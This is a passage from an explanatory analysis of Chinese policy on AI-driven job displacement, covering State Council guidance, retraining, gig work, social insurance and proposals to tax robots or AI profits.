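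The call for caution also doesn't fit well with the evidence on young professionals. Programmers, translators and accountants are among the workers most exposed to language models, but Chinese officials don't usually mean their industries when they say "labour-intensive". The passage is more relevant to factory workers, drivers and waiters, whom robots may replace. A buffer period also doesn't help young professionals whom companies never hired.

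Risk assessment is the closest thing to a binding new check. It is compulsory when officials review an AI project that could cause heavy job losses and is in a field where the state controls market entry. It would probably apply to a robotaxi service that needs a permit, but not to a company buying bookkeeping software, which normally requires no such permission. The State Council didn't define heavy losses. Officials must arrange support for the workers if a project would cause such losses, but they don't have to reject the project.

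The State Council also ordered a special survey to track how far AI has spread, which jobs it creates and replaces, and how demand for skills is changing. It told departments to share employment data, and it plans to set up research centres on AI and jobs. The survey could fill the largest gap in the Chinese evidence, which relies heavily on job advertisements, if it follows the same people and companies over time and officials publish the results.

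Wang's emphasis in November on dangerous and exhausting work was consistent with the opinions, although he was discussing how to spread AI further. The clearest intervention on behalf of human workers that month was the renewed support for live-action short dramas. Farquharson had interpreted earlier support for actors as a partial adjustment, similar to how Beijing deals with overcapacity in other industries, rather than a retreat from AI.

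### Retraining people for AI jobs

The government is responding to job losses from AI mainly by preparing people for new work. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, has promoted data labelling, AI video production and the training of industrial robots as opportunities. Data annotators mark up text, pictures or recordings, such as by outlining every pedestrian in a street scene, so that a model can learn from them. AI trainers correct and rate a model's answers.

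Some skills are in short supply. Huanqiu's *把握产业变革下的三重就业机遇* (2026) ("Three job opportunities amid industrial change") cites market data showing 3.5 openings for every qualified AI specialist and 5.2 for every robotics specialist. But these are technical jobs, and a dismissed clerk can't fill one after a short course. The clerk could start annotation work quickly, but the prospects there are much worse. Social media users quoted by Farquharson complain of low pay, repetitive tasks, little chance of promotion and certificates that employers don't value. These complaints don't establish what annotators typically earn, but they give a displaced office worker good reason to hesitate. Some young people also doubt that the new jobs will last, since further automation could remove them.

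In its October opinions, the State Council calls for central and western regions to take on data labelling while the east concentrates on the core AI industry. This may bring work to poorer provinces, but the layoffs journalists have described were mostly in cities such as Beijing and Hangzhou. A designer laid off there would have to move for the work, or do it remotely in competition with people whose living costs are lower.

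Subsidised training is also limited in scale. The government subsidised more than 11 million training places in 2025, according to Huanqiu, and aimed for more than 10 million in 2026. The places cover every subject, from care work to electric cars, and one person can take several courses. Even if every place went to a different one of the 70 million people Citi considers at risk, training them all would take about seven years.

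China's support for displaced coal workers gives some idea of what doing more would cost. Between 2016 and 2020 the central government committed 100 billion yuan to early retirement, severance and other help for an estimated 1.3 million of them, according to ChinaTalk. That is about 77,000 yuan per worker. Local governments were expected to contribute similar sums. At the central government's rate alone, supporting 1 million people displaced by AI would cost 77 billion yuan, and 70 million would cost 5.4 trillion.

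In the mining city of Wuhai, the money helped prevent unrest, and by 2020 the chemical industry employed more people than coal did. But officials there knew which workers would lose their jobs and could attract a particular industry to employ them. AI affects many occupations in many places at once, and it is unclear which industry could hire translators, bookkeepers and film crews.

Local governments also have less money now. ChinaTalk reports that some civil servants were once informally promised at least six months' wages a year, and that this has fallen to at least three. A government that struggles to pay its own staff is unlikely to fund long courses for laid-off workers.

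Skills accounts are meant to solve the funding problem by having the state, the employer and the worker all pay into a fund for the worker's training. An account that workers keep when they change jobs would also give employers less reason to fear that they are paying to train a competitor's staff.

But savings build up slowly. If each of the three contributed 1% of a monthly wage of 8,000 yuan, the account would grow by 2,880 yuan a year. After ten years it could pay for a serious course, but someone dismissed after one year could afford little. A graduate who has never had a job would have nothing unless the state paid in first. The October opinions don't include such accounts.

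### Flexible work as a safety net

Delivery riding, ride-hailing and other flexible jobs let people earn money soon after losing a permanent job. Some economists in Farquharson's survey therefore see them as a safety net until better jobs appear. Others fear a lasting shift to worse-paid and less productive work. For example, a programmer who delivers meals for two years has an income but does not gain the experience that software companies increasingly demand.

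AI may be increasing the use of flexible workers. Liu Xing, Zhang Haotian and Tian Xuan studied Chinese job advertisements from 2014 to 2024 in *人工智能、人力资本结构与灵活用工* ("AI, human capital structure and flexible employment"). When companies' AI exposure was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference), the flexible share of the workers they wanted to hire was 1.13 percentage points higher.

They attribute this to AI simplifying some tasks so much that a cheaper temporary worker can do them with its help. Companies advertised fewer permanent jobs and more flexible ones for people with less education and experience, and the companies' profit margins improved. Flexible employment gives these workers an option when they are displaced, but it also replaced permanent jobs they might have had.

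Gig work may also be only a temporary refuge. ChinaTalk puts the number of gig workers at 200 million and warns that robotaxis and delivery drones threaten their jobs. If AI pushes office workers into driving while self-driving cars reduce the need for drivers, more people will compete for less work.

Other economists look to state-owned companies to absorb graduates. Some regions require at least half of these companies' new recruits to be recent graduates. However, a 2023 study cited by ChinaTalk found that employment gains linked to government subsidies reversed a year later. One Zhihu user said a company had hired hundreds of graduates it didn't need, and that most had resigned or been laid off after a year.

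### Wider social insurance

Insurance protects workers' income whichever job they lose, and it doesn't require officials to guess which occupations will grow. It would also keep households spending, which matters if job cuts and weak demand reinforce each other. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, Cai wants better social welfare and reform of household registration, which ties many public services to a person's official home. Without that reform, a migrant who loses a job in Shanghai may have a weaker claim to help than a neighbour registered there.

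In its October opinions, the State Council supports part of this agenda. It would bring more flexible workers into the employee pension scheme and extend work-injury insurance to more platform workers. These changes would make gig work less precarious, but they wouldn't replace a lost wage. Unemployment benefits do, but the State Council promised only to pay them promptly and in full to people who already qualify.

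In 2025, Liu Qingfeng, the head of the AI company iFlytek, proposed special insurance for people who lose their jobs to AI, along with a grace period of 6–12 months before layoffs. Under such insurance, someone would have to decide in each case whether AI was the cause. A company might have lost customers and bought new software in the same month, and its dismissed workers would need the money whatever the cause. Extending ordinary unemployment insurance avoids having to decide.

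The main doubts are about money and time. Many proposals rely on value-added tax (VAT), which is already a major source of revenue. VAT has one advantage over social insurance contributions, because a company that replaces an employee with software stops paying contributions for that person but still owes VAT on its sales. But consumers pay much of the tax through higher prices, so raising the rate to fund benefits would take back some of the spending the benefits were meant to support.

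One economist in Farquharson's survey warns that such reforms could take 10 to 20 years, and that falling prices and weak demand could be entrenched by then. Pensions in particular do not increase a 23-year-old's spending now.

### A tax on robots or AI profits

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates suggested taxing robots in 2017 and returned to the idea in August 2026, when he also raised the possibility of taxing AI tokens. According to TMTPost, he worries that automation will reduce the taxes and contributions collected on wages just as more people need benefits and training.

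In China, supporters could point out that employers pay social contributions on wages but not on software. Tax rules for equipment have also become more generous. From 2024 to 2027, companies can deduct the full cost of equipment worth up to 5 million yuan in the year they buy it. At the standard 25% rate, a profitable company that buys a 3-million-yuan machine saves 750,000 yuan in tax that year, instead of 75,000 yuan a year for ten years. But the rule covers equipment in general, and companies can deduct wages too, so it is not a special subsidy for automation.

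The International Monetary Fund opposes a special tax on AI or robots because it is hard to define what to tax and the tax could discourage useful investment. Robot arms are easy to count, but it is harder to count the AI in an office program that checks contracts, drafts emails and corrects spelling. A tax on tokens would be easier to calculate, but a hospital that uses AI to find tumours would pay the same rate per token as a company that uses it to replace its call centre.

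Some Chinese economists discuss taxing monopoly profits from AI instead. In principle this does less harm, because a company pays only on unusually high profits and not on each machine it installs. Even so, they fear it would discourage companies from modernising. The tax would also raise little in industries where competition has already forced companies to pass the savings on to customers. The price of AI short dramas, for instance, has fallen almost to the cost of computing.

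Lü Guoquan of the All-China Federation of Trade Unions has drawn attention to foreign measures that China could copy. They include forbidding companies to replace more than 30% of the workers in one type of job, requiring them to spend part of their savings from automation on training, and charging an extra tax of 0.5–3% to fund unemployment benefits. The amount a company paid would depend on what was taxed. For a company with sales of 100 million yuan, a wage bill of 30 million and profits of 5 million, a 3% tax could mean 3 million yuan if charged on sales, 900,000 on wages or 150,000 on profits. A company could get around the 30% limit by redefining jobs or by not replacing people who leave.

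### Whether the policy does too little or too much

The text of the October opinions supports critics who think the government does too little for displaced workers. Most of the new protections are voluntary or vague, and the money for them has to come largely from existing budgets. Enforcement is also doubtful. ChinaTalk cites the sociologist Ching Kwan Lee, who argues that Beijing expects local officials both to promote business and to enforce labour law. An official in Chongqing can report progress towards 90% AI adoption, but has no comparable figure for workers who found new jobs under the opinions.

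The opposite criticism is that protecting jobs holds back productivity. China has an ageing population and now earns less from each additional yuan of investment, so it needs other sources of growth. If companies keep people in jobs that software could do, those people are not available for work that only humans can do.

A 2025 study by Yang Liu, Peng Haigen and colleagues, *人工智能、劳动力市场摩擦与货币政策“稳就业”调控效应* ("AI, labour market frictions and monetary policy's effect on stabilising employment"), describes such a trade-off in a model of the economy. When the central bank makes borrowing cheaper, companies in the model tend to expand through AI instead of hiring. Giving the central bank an employment goal means fewer workers are replaced excessively, but investment and output are also lower than they would otherwise have been. The study is about interest rates, not rules on layoffs or AI adoption,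 so it supports the general argument but doesn't show what the October opinions would cost the economy.

Cai (2025) argues in *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业* ("Guiding AI to create more and better jobs") that there are ways to raise productivity other than reducing labour, and that innovation has other purposes besides raising productivity. The insurer that kept all 300 of its customer service employees illustrates the first point, since it became more productive by answering more queries. But few companies can do the same while demand is weak.

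For now, companies may lose less by being cautious than the productivity argument implies. In a global survey by the consultancy KPMG, cited by Xinhua, 88% of companies had built AI agents into their systems but only 24% were earning a return. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese government-affiliated institute, told Xinhua that agents were still too unreliable on long tasks for most core business. A company that waits a year before replacing staff with agents may lose nothing and may avoid having to rehire people, but the same delay will become more expensive as the tools improve.

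Policies that protect workers' incomes instead of their jobs conflict less with promoting AI. Companies could adopt AI as fast as they liked, and their former employees would have time to look for suitable work. The Chinese government can control the pace of adoption more easily than it can find spare money, which may explain why it has asked companies to be careful before it has promised their workers much more support.
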